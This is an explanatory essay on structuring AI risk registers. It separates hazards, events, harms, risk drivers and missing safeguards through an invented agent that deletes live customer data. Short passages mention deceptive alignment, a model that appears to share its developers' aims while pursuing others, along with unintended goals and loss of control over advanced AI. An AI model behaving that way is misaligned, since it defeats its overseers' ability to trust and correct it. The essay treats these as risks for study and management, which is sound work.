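# Separating risks, risk drivers and missing safeguards in AI risk frameworks

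## What a risk register records and the terms it uses

A risk register lists the risks that an organisation has identified. Each entry usually includes a short description, an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be, the name of the person responsible for the risk, and a planned response. Companies, project teams and government departments keep risk registers, and people who manage the risks of AI systems have adopted them too.

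Lists of risks, including those in AI frameworks, often mix different kinds of items. "The AI agent can delete customer data" describes something that can cause harm. "The agent's instructions are unclear" describes a condition that makes harm more likely. "Nobody checks the agent's commands" describes a missing safeguard. Anyone acting on the list needs to tell these apart, because removing the agent's access, rewriting its instructions and adding a check are separate jobs, often for different people.

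### What the register is for and who uses it

A register is mainly a means of communication. The engineers who run a computer system know its weak points, but the executives who set the budget usually do not. NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), a guide from the US standards agency for companies and federal agencies, describes how this information is passed up. The staff of each important system keep a register for it. People higher up combine these registers, convert the ratings to a common scale and rank the entries. They then draw up a risk profile, a shorter list of the most significant risks, which senior officials or company directors use to decide which risks to address and where to spend money. A badly worded entry can therefore reach people who may not know the system well enough to notice the problem.

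The UK Government's *The Orange Book Management of Risk* applies to every central department and its arm's length public bodies. Their boards must follow its main principles or explain publicly why they have not. The UK also has a National Risk Register, whose 2023 edition covers the most serious risks facing the country, according to the National Audit Office's *Overcoming challenges to managing risks in government* (2023).

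The template in the NIST guide has twelve columns. Four identify the entry by number, priority, description and category. Three record the assessed likelihood, the assessed impact and a rating that combines them. Three more cover the type, cost and content of the response, and the last two give the owner and current status. The UK Government's guidance on project delivery has a similar list but adds items such as the date someone raised the risk, a target rating, and "velocity", which is how quickly the risk would affect objectives if it occurred.

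The British project guidance says the owner column should name an individual who is in a position to manage the risk, and it warns against assigning many risks to one person. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) say that a register for AI systems should include the scope and assumptions behind the entries, the methods used to find them, and a history of changes.

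Most confusion between risks, their drivers and missing safeguards starts in the description column. NIST recommends writing a scenario there, such as builders cutting a fibre-optic cable that had no protective conduit, which disconnects the data centre and leaves the organisation unable to use its financial systems. The missing conduit is part of the scenario and does not get its own row. The UK Government's project guidance similarly says that a description consists of a cause, an event and an impact, and that causes are "not risks in themselves". The Orange Book warns against entries that merely state the opposite of an objective. "We fail to protect customer data" would be one, and it doesn't help the owner work out what to do.

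### An invented example, first as a flat list

The following case is invented. A company lets an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks, run commands on its live customer database. Before the launch the team meets to discuss what could go wrong, and someone types up the answers under the heading "Risks":

- The agent can change or delete live data.
- The agent runs a destructive command.
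- Live customer records disappear.
- Customers lose their records permanently.
- The agent's instructions are unclear.
- Nobody has to approve destructive commands.
- There is no tested backup.

A careful team would want every one of these lines on paper. But the list describes one risk, and it looks like seven.

### The terms

A hazard is a potential source of harm. Two international documents define it this way, almost word for word. ISO 31073 is the risk vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces unchanged. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, helps people who draft product standards to address safety. In the example, the hazard is the agent's power to change live data, which exists even when nothing goes wrong.

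A trigger is a direct cause that can by itself set off the harmful event if nothing stops it. In this example, the trigger is a destructive command. The event is the moment the hazard gets out of control, which here is the deletion of live records. ISO 31073 defines "event" much more broadly, as any occurrence or change of circumstances, including something expected that fails to happen. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines a "hazardous event" as an event that can cause harm, which is closer to the sense needed here.

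Harm is the injury or loss to people, property, rights or the environment that results from the event. In the example, the harm is the customers' permanent loss of their records. The event and the harm are separate because the deletion could still happen with a working backup, but customers would then lose very little.

A risk is the possibility that a hazard leads to an event and to harm. Likelihood is an estimate of the chance that this happens, given in words or numbers, and severity is an estimate of how bad the harm would be. Many registers use "impact" or "consequence" instead of "severity". Ziosi and colleagues point out that risk managers treat "likelihood" and "probability" as synonyms, but statisticians do not.

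A risk driver is a condition that raises the likelihood or severity of harm without being the source of it. For example, unclear instructions cannot delete anything themselves, but they make an agent with access more likely to misread a task and send the wrong command. ISO defines the term more loosely, as a "factor that has a major influence on risk". By that definition, nearly everything on the team's list would qualify, including the hazard and the missing backup.

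A safeguard is a measure that prevents the event or limits its harm. ISO's term is "control", and Guide 51's is "protective measure", with examples ranging from protective devices to training and supervision. The company could prevent the deletion by requiring a person to approve destructive commands, or limit the harm afterwards by keeping a backup. A missing safeguard is one that is needed but is absent, unfit or not working. The example includes the word "tested" because a company whose backup turns out to be unusable still lacks the safeguard. Neither ISO 31073 nor Guide 51 has an entry for a missing safeguard, although ISO 31073 includes a note that controls may not have the intended or assumed effect.

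Inherent risk is the level of risk before accounting for safeguards, and residual risk is the level that remains after them. NIST mostly prefers the term "current risk" to "inherent risk", because an organisation will typically have taken some precautions before it opens a register. The invented company has neither the approval step nor the backup, so its inherent and current levels are the same. They would differ once it added either safeguard.

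In *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Schuett (2022) also read the draft of the EU's AI law as assuming that some residual risk remains even when a provider meets all the specific requirements for high-risk systems. On this reading, the article on risk management requires providers to identify that risk and reduce it to an acceptable level. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers of the most capable general-purpose models increasingly use marginal risk, which is the difference in risk from a chosen baseline such as a competitor's model. This measure can hide a slow rise in absolute risk because the baseline keeps moving.

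With these terms the team can sort its list:

| Part | In the invented example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent's power to change live data |
| Trigger | A destructive command |
| Event | Deletion of live records |
| Harm | Permanent loss for customers |
| Risk driver | Unclear instructions |
| Missing safeguards | An approval step; a tested backup |

The register then needs a single entry: an agent with the power to change live data could run a destructive command, delete live records and leave customers with a permanent loss. That entry should list the unclear instructions and the two missing safeguards as things the owner can change. The same parts can also go into a bow-tie diagram, which runs from triggers through the event to the harms. Guides to such diagrams call the trigger a "threat".

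### Two definitions of risk

The other widely used definition of risk, found in ISO 31073 and the ISO 31000 guidelines on risk management, is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The US Office of Management and Budget and the British government have adopted this wording. The effect can be good or bad, so a product that might sell better than planned also carries risk in this sense.

The ISO definition leaves out harm. ISO 31073 covers risks that organisations face, so the customers' loss in the example counts only if it affects one of the company's objectives, such as keeping its customers or obeying the law. A note in the standard ties objectives to the needs and expectations of interested parties, including people affected by a decision. But this link is indirect, and a company with narrow objectives could still rate the deletion as minor.

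ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the ...". The probability depends on exposure to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the possibilities of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the example, exposure increases the longer the agent has access, a destructive command causes the hazardous event, and a backup limits the harm.

The EU AI Act defines risk in almost the same way, as shown in *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions.

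Definitions of this type leave out benefits, such as the working hours that the agent saves, so somebody has to weigh the benefits separately. Guide 51 also defines harm narrowly, as damage to health, property or the environment. An AI system that turns down loan applicants because of their ethnicity violates their rights but may not damage anyone's health or property.

The AI Act seems to cover a broader range of harms, but readers have to infer this because Article 3, as it stood in May 2026, defined neither "harm" nor "hazard". Its definition of a "serious incident" includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and its definition of "systemic risk" mentions fundamental rights and society as a whole.

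Ziosi and colleagues take the overall process from ISO 31000 but give priority to Guide 51 for the content, because they argue that protecting life and physical integrity comes first with the most capable AI systems. Guide 51's harm-based definition is probably better for sorting a register, since the team has to write down who gets hurt and how. It needs a notion of harm that includes rights.

### Words that cover more than one part

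Neither definition of risk mentions hazards, drivers or safeguards. ISO uses the term "risk source" for any element that, alone or in combination, can give rise to risk. Ziosi and colleagues explain that hazards are only one class of risk source. High voltage is a hazard because it is harmful by its nature, while poor data and unclear authority over decisions are risk sources but not hazards. A register with a "risk source" column would therefore list the agent's access to live data and its unclear instructions together, without distinguishing between them.

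The term "risk source" can also cover missing safeguards. The UK Government's Orange Book uses ISO's definition of a risk source to define "cause", and its sample causes include "poor assurance mechanisms" and a failure to monitor a supplier's finances.

"Threat" is used even less consistently. In ISO 31073 it means a potential source of danger, harm or another undesirable outcome, which is hard to distinguish from a hazard. In the UK Government's project guidance it means a risk that could have a negative effect on objectives, and in bow-tie guides it means the trigger. Translation can add to the confusion, since the French *risque* can mean both the risk and the hazard, according to the entry *risk* (2013) in Electropedia, an online technical vocabulary. To prevent such misunderstandings, OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, drew up a lexicon of risk terms through rounds of expert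 consultation.

Confusion over risk terms is older than AI, but writing about AI has added to it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) observes that AI authors often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although the fields that supplied the words distinguish between them. Its example of a hazard is a language model that generates biased text which harms some groups more than others. The risk is then a judgement of how severe and how likely this is. Even in this example, it is hard to separate the source of harm from the event, since a model that is already generating biased text looks more like an event.

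Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, found similar confusion between risks and harms in published AI taxonomies. A Microsoft taxonomy listed "inadequate fail-safes", a missing safeguard, as a type of harm. Their own distinction is not quite right, though, because they describe risks as negative impacts that will occur and harms as damage that has already occurred. Under Guide 51, a risk may never lead to harm, and a harm can lie in the future. The invented company's customers have lost nothing so far, but their permanent loss is still the harm to record in the register.

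## Hazards and the events they can lead to

A hazard can exist for years without hurting anyone. The invented company's agent has the power to change live data from launch, and on most days this causes no harm. For customers to lose their records, several things have to happen in order. The agent misreads a task and sends a command to delete records. Nobody stops the command, so the database deletes the live records. The company then finds that it has no working backup, so the loss is permanent.

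Risk analysts call an account like this a scenario. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a complete scenario contains the hazard or trigger, the conditions that must already hold, the intermediate events in causal order, the points where a safeguard could work or fail, and the final harm.

A register entry is much shorter, but it must still include the event, because the likelihood column makes no sense without one. The chance that the agent "can delete live data" is 100 per cent, but knowing this doesn't help the company judge how likely it is to lose any. The chance that the agent deletes live records in the next year is hard to estimate, but an estimate would be useful. Severity also depends on the event, since the same access could lead to the loss of one test account or of every customer's history.

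*The Right Way to Enumerate Risks*, an article by the risk consultant Rod Farrar in Insurance Thought Leadership, suggests a quick check of whether anyone could investigate an entry after it came true, as they would a plane crash. Someone could investigate a deletion, but not "the agent has access", because nothing has happened yet.

### Hillson's sentence form

In *Project risks* (2000), David Hillson, a British consultant on project risk, proposed writing each risk register entry as a sentence with three parts: a definite cause, an uncertain event that may happen because of it, and the effect this would have on one or more objectives. In one of his examples, a project has to use new hardware, so the team might meet unexpected errors when it connects the parts, which would put the project over budget.

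Hillson also uses wording to tell causes, risks and effects apart. Causes are facts, so they take the present tense ("is", "has", "has not"). Risks take "may", "might" or "possibly". Effects take "would", because they follow only if the event happens. He admits that effects are the hardest to phrase, since English speakers also use "will" and "could" for them, and "could" is one of his words for risks.

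The invented company's single entry passes these tests if we change its verbs to say that the agent "has" the power to change live data, that it "might" delete live records, and that customers "would" lose them permanently.

The form separates the event from its causes and effects, but a team using it still has to sort the causes into hazards, risk drivers and missing safeguards. Hillson's examples of causes include an unproven technology and a lack of skilled staff. The technology could be a hazard, while the lack of staff is a risk driver or a missing safeguard, depending on what the staff were supposed to do.

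In a comment under his 2015 blog post *When is a risk not a risk (Part 2)*, Hillson wrote that one cause can produce several risks and one risk can have several causes. Likewise, he wrote, one risk can have several effects and several risks can lead to the same effect. He has beginners start with one cause, one risk and one effect.

Hillson's advice on recording risks seems less sound. If a register has only one description field, he would enter only the event and leave out its cause and effect. Executives would then read "The agent might delete live records" without learning why that might happen or who it would harm.

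### Why causes and effects make poor entries

Hillson keeps causes out of the list mainly because they distort the ranking. A cause is already true, so its correct likelihood score is 100 per cent, while a genuine risk scores lower. If the team gives both the same severity, the cause ranks higher. In the invented register, "the agent's instructions are unclear" would outrank "the agent deletes live records", even though the unclear instructions matter only because they make a deletion more likely.

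Hillson argues from the logic of scoring and offers no data from real registers. People may not score so literally. Someone who sees "unclear instructions" might instead estimate the chance of a deletion without saying so. The entry would then get a sensible rank, but a colleague reading the number couldn't tell what it measured.

Hillson (2014), in *Risks with 100% Probability*, says that he used to disagree with colleagues who believed a risk could have a probability of 100%, and that they were right. A company may be certain to run a trial but not know whether it will take ten days or twenty. It may be certain that it doesn't fully understand a customer's requirement, or that it has blind spots. Hillson (2012) had already described these types of risk in *Risk is More Than Uncertain Future Events*. In each, the uncertainty lies in the effect, and the usual grid of probability against impact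 cannot rank them. If the effect is certain too, Hillson calls the item an issue, meaning a problem the company already has.

The revision weakens the 2000 argument. Unclear instructions are also certain, and their effect is also uncertain, so certainty alone can't show that an item is only a cause. The argument still supports a narrower, useful rule that a team shouldn't put a present fact and the chance of a future event in the same likelihood column and then sort by it.

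Hillson objects to listing effects because nobody can act on them directly. They don't exist yet, and will occur only if something else happens first. A risk owner who receives the entry "customers lose their records" has to find out how that could happen before doing anything. The risk statement should still include the effect, and describe it specifically. *Writing Good Risk Statements*, published by ISACA, an association of IT governance professionals, notes that "damage to reputation" may hardly matter to a company with a monopoly.

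But backups exist to limit effects, so the objection goes too far if it means that nobody can do anything about them. Hillson himself allows for responses that block the effect after the event. Farrar estimates that people can do nothing about the consequences in about 80 per cent of cases, but he gives no source for the figure.

Hillson also says that causes are often impossible to tackle. That is true of a project whose contract requires the new hardware, but less true of the invented company, which could remove the agent's access tomorrow. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that removing the hazard is the first thing to try in safety engineering. Readers of a register that hid its causes would not see that option.

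### Three AI entries rewritten

"Dangerous capabilities" is a common entry in lists of AI risks, and in surveys experts have ranked it against other items. A full statement of one such risk would be: "The model can find and exploit software flaws and anyone can open an account, so a criminal group might use it to shut down a hospital's network, and patients would miss urgent treatment."

The original entry had no attacker, target or victim. Once the team adds them, one capability needs several entries, because a criminal group attacking a hospital and a government attacking a power grid differ in both likelihood and severity. The team also has to say what the model contributes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways a model could contribute to a cyberattack. The model could make each step more likely to succeed, allow more attacks in the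 same time, bring in less skilled attackers, or help coordinate the stages. Limiting who can open an account might keep out novices but do little to stop a skilled group.

"Hallucination" means that a language model states something false as if it were true. Ziosi and colleagues treat it as a propensity of the model, which makes it a source of risk. Rewriting the entry as "the model might give a false answer" passes Hillson's test of wording because it contains "might", but the entry still fails because a busy service will almost certainly give a false answer today. The uncertain event is a possible consequence of the false answer: "The hospital's assistant sometimes invents drug doses, so a nurse might give a patient ten times the right dose, and the patient would be seriously injured."

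This version treats the false dose as a trigger, which a pharmacist could catch between the model's answer and the injection. The original entry mentioned only the model, so the natural response was to wait for a better one.

For some owners, the error rate itself is the concern. A publisher that pays editors to correct a model's mistakes knows there will be mistakes, but not whether correcting them will take one hour a day or five. Hillson described this kind of variability in 2014. The publisher would learn more from a range of hours than from a likelihood score.

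"Bias" can refer to almost any part of the chain: lopsided training data, a tendency in the model, an unfair decision, or the discrimination a person suffers. In an example about public services, Touzet and colleagues classify bias from unequal historical data as the hazardous condition and the discriminatory allocation of services as the accident. Companies don't always classify them this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an NVIDIA document that lists "at-scale discrimination" as a hazard, next to cyber offence and manipulation.

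For a bank, a full statement might read, "The bank trained its model on past decisions that disadvantaged an ethnic group, so the model might reject qualified applicants from that group, and they would lose access to credit because of their ethnicity." A chatbot would need a different statement, because Khlaaf pairs biased text from a language model with discrimination, incitement and radicalisation, and a loan model is unlikely to lead to radicalisation.

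The rewriting also raises the question of whether "might" is accurate. If the bank has already measured the model rejecting qualified applicants from that group, the event has happened, and it would be wrong to list it as a possible future event instead of an issue to fix now.

### Whether a capability is a hazard, an event or a risk

Touzet and colleagues say that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves, and Jackson and colleagues say nearly the same. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, since Papadatos and Malcolm Murray worked on both papers. But the reasoning is sound, because a test score measures what a model can do, not who will use it, against whom, or how much harm would follow.

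According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers of the most advanced models mostly decide how much risk to accept by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that require extra safeguards. These thresholds are not directly tied to a particular accident or harm, which makes the safeguards harder to justify.

Feakins and colleagues classify capabilities differently in their paper on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. They take their definitions of "hazard" and "hazardous event" from ISO/IEC Guide 51. They build an example around two "hazardous events": the capability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Elsewhere in the paper, they call deceptive alignment a hazard.

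Under the quoted definitions, a CBRN capability is a hazard, because nothing has happened when a model merely has it. There is a case for treating the gain of a capability as an event, though. A developer doesn't know in advance what a new model will be able to do, and gaining a capability is a change in circumstances, which is enough for an event in ISO's broad sense. A developer could write, "We are training a larger model on scientific papers, so it might become able to guide a novice through making a pathogen." But that sentence doesn't name a harm. The new capability only creates a hazard, and somebody would still have to use it to cause harm.

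The choice of event affects which safeguards count as preventive. If the event is the model having the capability, only measures that stop the model from acquiring it count, such as filtering the training data. If the event is an attack that uses the model, refusals, account checks and monitoring also count. The example in Feakins and colleagues fits the second case better. They reason that filtering can't remove all the relevant knowledge, so the developer should train the model to refuse harmful requests and add further safety training for the requests that still get through. These steps make misuse less likely but leave much of the capability in place.

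A capability is best recorded as a hazard, but a model can also be hazardous because of what it does badly. Jackson and colleagues describe a method for finding hazards that arise from either competence or incompetence. The invented agent has both kinds, because it can run commands and can misread its task.

Feakins and colleagues raise another problem with goal misspecification, where developers give a system a goal that differs from what they want. They ask whether this becomes a hazardous event only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage or a certain number of deaths, and who decides. Greater potential damage makes a hazard more severe but doesn't turn it into an event. It is harder to settle who decides which hazards to include.

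### How the scope of the register fixes the event

Any event has causes before it and consequences after it, so an analyst could seemingly pick any link in the chain and call it the event. In *Practical Approach in Project Risk Definitions*, Abdolmohammadi (2025) makes this objection using the example of a construction project. A poor evaluation of bids leads to an unqualified contractor, then to bad engineering, changed lists of materials, late purchases and a late project. Abdolmohammadi draws three risk statements from this chain, each with a different link in the middle. He would replace Hillson's form with a chain of any length, in which any link may be certain or uncertain.

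False information is also treated sometimes as a harm and sometimes as a cause of harm. Touzet and colleagues give the spread of harmful misinformation as an example of a harm, but their example of a destabilised election includes convincing AI-made fakes among the causes. Elsner (2026), in *These are the top 10 risks in 2026*, reports that the World Economic Forum's list for 2026 has false information and societal polarisation as separate entries among the top three short-term risks. Yet in another Forum article, *Cognitive manipulation and AI will shape disinformation in 2026*, Singh and Jagolinzer (2026) describe people manipulating public perception to fuel polarisation.

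Which link in a causal chain counts as the event depends on the job of whoever owns the risk register. For a media regulator, the event might be a broadcaster airing a fabricated report, and the harm is that the public believes something false. For a ministry that tries to prevent political violence, the event is a riot, and false information is a driver that makes riots more likely. Both registers are correct. Either owner could keep Abdolmohammadi's chain as a fuller record, but would still have to choose which link to score.

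This reply works well for the regulator and the ministry, but less well for the developer of a general-purpose model, whose scope is hard to define. Ziosi and colleagues point out that other companies adapt such models and reuse them across many sectors, and that there is no standard method for listing who depends on whom or who is responsible where their systems meet. A developer could end its register at "the model produces a false article" and leave the riot to others, who may have no register. The developer has an interest in how the scope is chosen, because that choice is partly about who is responsible.

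Defining the scope doesn't settle how to record causal loops either. ioplus' *Global risks are rising and the future looks stormy, WEF warns* reports that the Forum regards disinformation and polarisation as both causes and effects. If divided people are more willing to believe false stories about their opponents, and the stories divide them further, then the ministry's register needs to list false information as both a cause and an effect of the riot. Hillson's sentence runs only from cause to effect. In his 2015 comment, he pointed to system dynamics, a way of modelling many connected causes and effects, for cases too complex for his form.

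Some risks have no clear event. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which is separate from the National Risk Register of acute risks, covers 26 medium- to long-term risks, including "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)". This entry would fail Farrar's check because investigators would have no particular day to look into. An owner could create an event by setting a threshold, such as AI systems handling half of all benefit claims without human review, but somebody would have to defend the choice of half.

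## Risk drivers: conditions that make harm more likely or worse

Unclear instructions, the risk driver in the invented example, act early in the chain, by leading the agent to send more destructive commands.

Drivers can act at other points in the chain too. Suppose the company adds the approval step but gives one engineer two hundred commands a day to check. A tired engineer will let more destructive commands through, even though the workload doesn't create any. If the company merges its national databases into one, a single deletion can reach every customer, although the agent makes no more mistakes than before.

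A driver can therefore raise the rate of triggers, weaken a safeguard or make the harm more severe, and some do more than one of these. People who plan for floods and earthquakes use a similar scheme. *Underlying disaster risk drivers*, a definition from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), covers conditions that increase exposure or vulnerability, or reduce capacity. Its examples include poverty, rapid and unplanned urbanisation, and a lack of regulations. The last of these could equally count as a missing safeguard.

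### Measuring the effect of a driver

To find out how much a driver matters, an analyst compares how often the event happens with it and without it:

event rate = p × r1 + (1 − p) × r0

Here p is the share of cases that have the driver, r1 is the rate of the event in those cases, and r0 is the rate in the rest.

In a hypothetical year, the agent carries out 10,000 tasks, half of them with unclear instructions. Nobody checks its commands yet, so every destructive command deletes live records, and the two happen at the same rate.

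| Instructions | Tasks a year | Share leading to a destructive command | Destructive commands a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear | 5,000 | 0.18% | 9 |
| Clear | 5,000 | 0.02% | 1 |
| All | 10,000 | 0.10% | 10 |

The formula gives 0.5 × 0.18% + 0.5 × 0.02% = 0.10%, or 10 destructive commands in 10,000 tasks. If every instruction were clear, all 10,000 tasks would have the lower rate and the agent would send 2. Unclear instructions therefore account for 8 of the 10. The tasks with unclear instructions produced 9, but they would have produced 1 even with clear instructions.

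The company probably can't rewrite everything. If it cut the unclear share from half to a quarter, the agent would send 6 destructive commands a year, so the company would get half of the possible benefit.

Epidemiologists do the same calculation for smoking and lung cancer. They subtract the lung cancer rate among people who have never smoked from the rate in the whole population, then divide the difference by the rate in the whole population. The result is the population attributable fraction, as *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* explains. In the agent's case, it is 80%.

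According to *Graphical comparisons of relative disease burden across multiple risk factors*, the media often misinterpret these fractions. The fractions describe a hypothetical population that is identical except that it lacks the risk factor, and they don't show which cases the factor caused. The company couldn't identify from its logs the eight commands that clear instructions would have prevented.

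The "otherwise identical" condition is also hard to meet. Staff may write clear instructions for routine jobs and vague ones for jobs they don't fully understand. Some of the gap between 0.18% and 0.02% would then come from the difficulty of the jobs, and better instructions would prevent fewer than eight commands. The company could test this by rewriting a random half of the unclear instructions and running both versions on a copy of the database. It would need thousands of tasks to see a difference because the rates are so low.

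Research on human error has produced figures as large as the ninefold gap in the example. According to slides from UKOPA (2007), an association of British pipeline operators, poor information can raise a person's error rate by up to 8 times, a shortage of time by up to 11 and an unfamiliar task by up to 17. The figures come from a method that J. C. Williams developed for the nuclear industry in the 1980s, using hundreds of experiments on human error. Language models may respond quite differently to these conditions.

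Multipliers like these can also produce probabilities above 1 when the starting rate is high. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, gives one type of complex task an average failure probability of 0.16, which time pressure can increase 11-fold. The product is 1.76, so analysts treat failure as certain. Measuring r1 and r0 directly avoids this problem.

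Several drivers can contribute to the same event. Suppose the company's live and test databases have nearly identical names, and 6 of the 10 commands would not occur if the names were different. Adding the 8 from unclear instructions gives 14, which is more than 10 because at least four commands needed both a vague instruction and a confusing name and are counted twice. Fixing either problem would have prevented those commands.

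The fractions of heart disease attributed to smoking, inactivity and other factors can also add up to more than 100%, according to *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*. The company can use its two figures to decide what to fix first, but it shouldn't add them. Once it has fixed the instructions, it should measure the effect of the names again.

### How the International AI Safety Report has treated drivers

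The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI. Governments set it up after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The report has treated risk drivers differently in each edition.

The May 2024 interim edition of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) separated risk drivers from risks. It covered the drivers in a section on "cross-cutting risk factors", which it defined as conditions that increase the likelihood or impact of risks. The section listed seven technical factors, including developers' poor understanding of how their models work, the speed at which a faulty system can reach large numbers of users, and the growing autonomy of AI systems. It also listed four societal factors, including competition for market share and the difficulty of tracking how people use the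 models.

This list separated risks from everything else but mixed drivers with missing safeguards. It included immature risk assessment methods and regulation that has difficulty keeping pace with AI, both of which are cases where a protection is absent or too weak.

The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), no longer had the heading. Instead, it had sections on technical and societal "challenges" for risk management and policymaking. Like the interim edition, it listed market concentration and "single points of failure" among the risks. A single point of failure is a component that many others depend on, such as one model behind the software of many hospitals. It harms nobody while it works, so it fits better as a driver that makes any failure more severe.

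The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) moved single points of failure from its risks to a list of ten challenges. The challenges fall into four categories: gaps in scientific understanding, information that developers have and outsiders lack, market failures (including competition), and problems of institutional design and coordination.

The new arrangement is an improvement because it keeps most drivers out of the list of risks. But "challenge" is vaguer than "risk factor". A policymaker who reads that something is a challenge learns that it makes the work harder, but not whether it makes an event more frequent, weakens a safeguard or worsens the harm. The glossary still defines "risk factors", much as the interim edition did. Its example is poor cybersecurity, which could help criminals obtain and misuse an AI system and would be a missing safeguard in this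 report's terms.

### Four drivers of AI risk

**Competition between developers** increases risk mostly by weakening safeguards. A leading model is expensive to develop but cheap to supply to each additional customer, so a company that releases a better model first can quickly take a large share of the market. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. The pressure to cut testing short affects any risk that testing might have caught, from false medical advice to help with cyberattacks.

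*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes how competitive pressure contributed to a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that system off. They feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad next to competitors' vehicles. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Some of the pressure came from inside the company, so having fewer competitors would not have removed all of it.

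**Opacity** means people can't explain why a model produces a particular output. As of February 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, researchers often could not trace how an input led to an output, and their tools for doing so required major simplifying assumptions. Opacity also weakens safeguards because it makes faults harder to find. A bank that can't tell why its model rejected an applicant may not notice that ethnicity played a part, and a developer may not notice that a model has learned an unintended goal. Opacity probably matters less when a criminal asks for harmful help and the model provides it.

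Opacity can also make competition more dangerous. If nobody can trace an injury to a developer's design choice, a court will struggle to hold the developer liable, and the developer has less reason to spend money on testing.

**Autonomy** is the degree to which a system acts without a person's involvement. If the invented company used a chatbot that only suggested commands, an engineer would have to read each one before running it. An agent runs commands itself, which removes that check. It also works faster than the engineer, so it may run more commands. Autonomy affects accidents like the deletion and also misuse, because an attacker can automate work that once needed a team.

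Autonomy is hard to classify because it can be a driver in one entry and part of the hazard in another. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2025) summarises a taxonomy by Steimers and Schneider that classes the degree of automation and control as a source of risk, a term that can cover both hazards and drivers. In the company's register, the hazard is the agent's power to change live data, and the driver is how freely the agent uses that power. For the risk that people lose control of an advanced AI system, the ability to plan and act alone is part of the hazard. A team should therefore classify such properties separately for each entry.

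**Scale of use** increases the number of events even when the error rate stays the same. If the agent's workload doubles to 20,000 tasks, the company should expect 20 destructive commands a year. Scale can also make a single event more severe, because a faulty update to a popular model reaches all its users at about the same time. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users within two months of its launch, as Bengio noted in the interim edition. Scale affects nearly every risk from ordinary use, including false answers, biased decisions and leaks of private data.

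Wide use also has a protective effect. The interim edition pointed out that when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, many more people can look for its faults. But the developer can't recall copies already downloaded, and finding a fault does little to stop someone who wants to misuse the model.

### Why risks with a shared driver occur together

Suppose the company has a second agent, which pays suppliers. One month in ten is a rush, when staff write hasty instructions for both agents. Each agent has a 20% chance of making a serious error in a rushed month and a 1% chance in a normal month. The formula gives each agent an average error chance of 2.9% a month.

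Both agents face the same rushes, which makes them more likely to fail in the same month. In a rushed month the chance that both fail is 20% × 20%, or 4%, and in a normal month it is 0.01%. Averaged over all months, this is about 0.41%, nearly five times the 0.08% (2.9% × 2.9%) expected if their errors were independent. The calculation assumes that hasty instructions are the only thing connecting the two agents.

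A company that assessed each agent separately would get both figures right and still be unprepared for a month in which the same few engineers had to restore its database and recover its payments.

The link could be stronger if both agents used the same model, because they might misread the same phrase in the same way. Bengio and colleagues warn of such correlated failures and add that even separately developed models may share weaknesses. They also say that evidence from systems in use is limited, so the size of the effect is unknown.

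The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related point about much larger disasters in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Two unrelated events that each have a one in a hundred chance will coincide only once in ten thousand times. People often worry about two catastrophes happening together, but anyone who thinks the combination deserves attention has to show what connects them. A shared driver could connect them, but the analyst still has to show that it has a large effect on both.

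### Incentives as a target for governments

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse draws attention to the last step before the harm, such as the car that didn't brake or the person who launched an attack. They propose also examining the incentives and circumstances behind many people's decisions, which they call a structural perspective. They compare this to explaining an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. If a careful developer slows down and a less careful one takes its customers, the overall risk may hardly change.

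AI can also be the driver of a risk that seems to have little to do with it. In one example, AI helps a country track its rival's nuclear missiles and submarines. The rival fears losing its ability to retaliate and is more tempted to escalate first in a crisis. This makes nuclear war more likely, even though the AI has worked as intended and nobody has used it to attack anyone.

Governments can change incentives that no single company can. A legislature can require every developer to carry out the same tests, so that a careful company doesn't lose customers by testing, and it can make developers liable for harm. Changing incentives between countries is harder because no authority stands above them. Countries would have to agree on the problem and what limits to set, and find ways to monitor each other and punish violations. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol and the Anti-Ballistic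 Missile Treaty as cases where countries cooperated over dangerous technology. Bengio and colleagues also mention the drawbacks of international coordination, which include long negotiations and less freedom for each country to try out its own rules.

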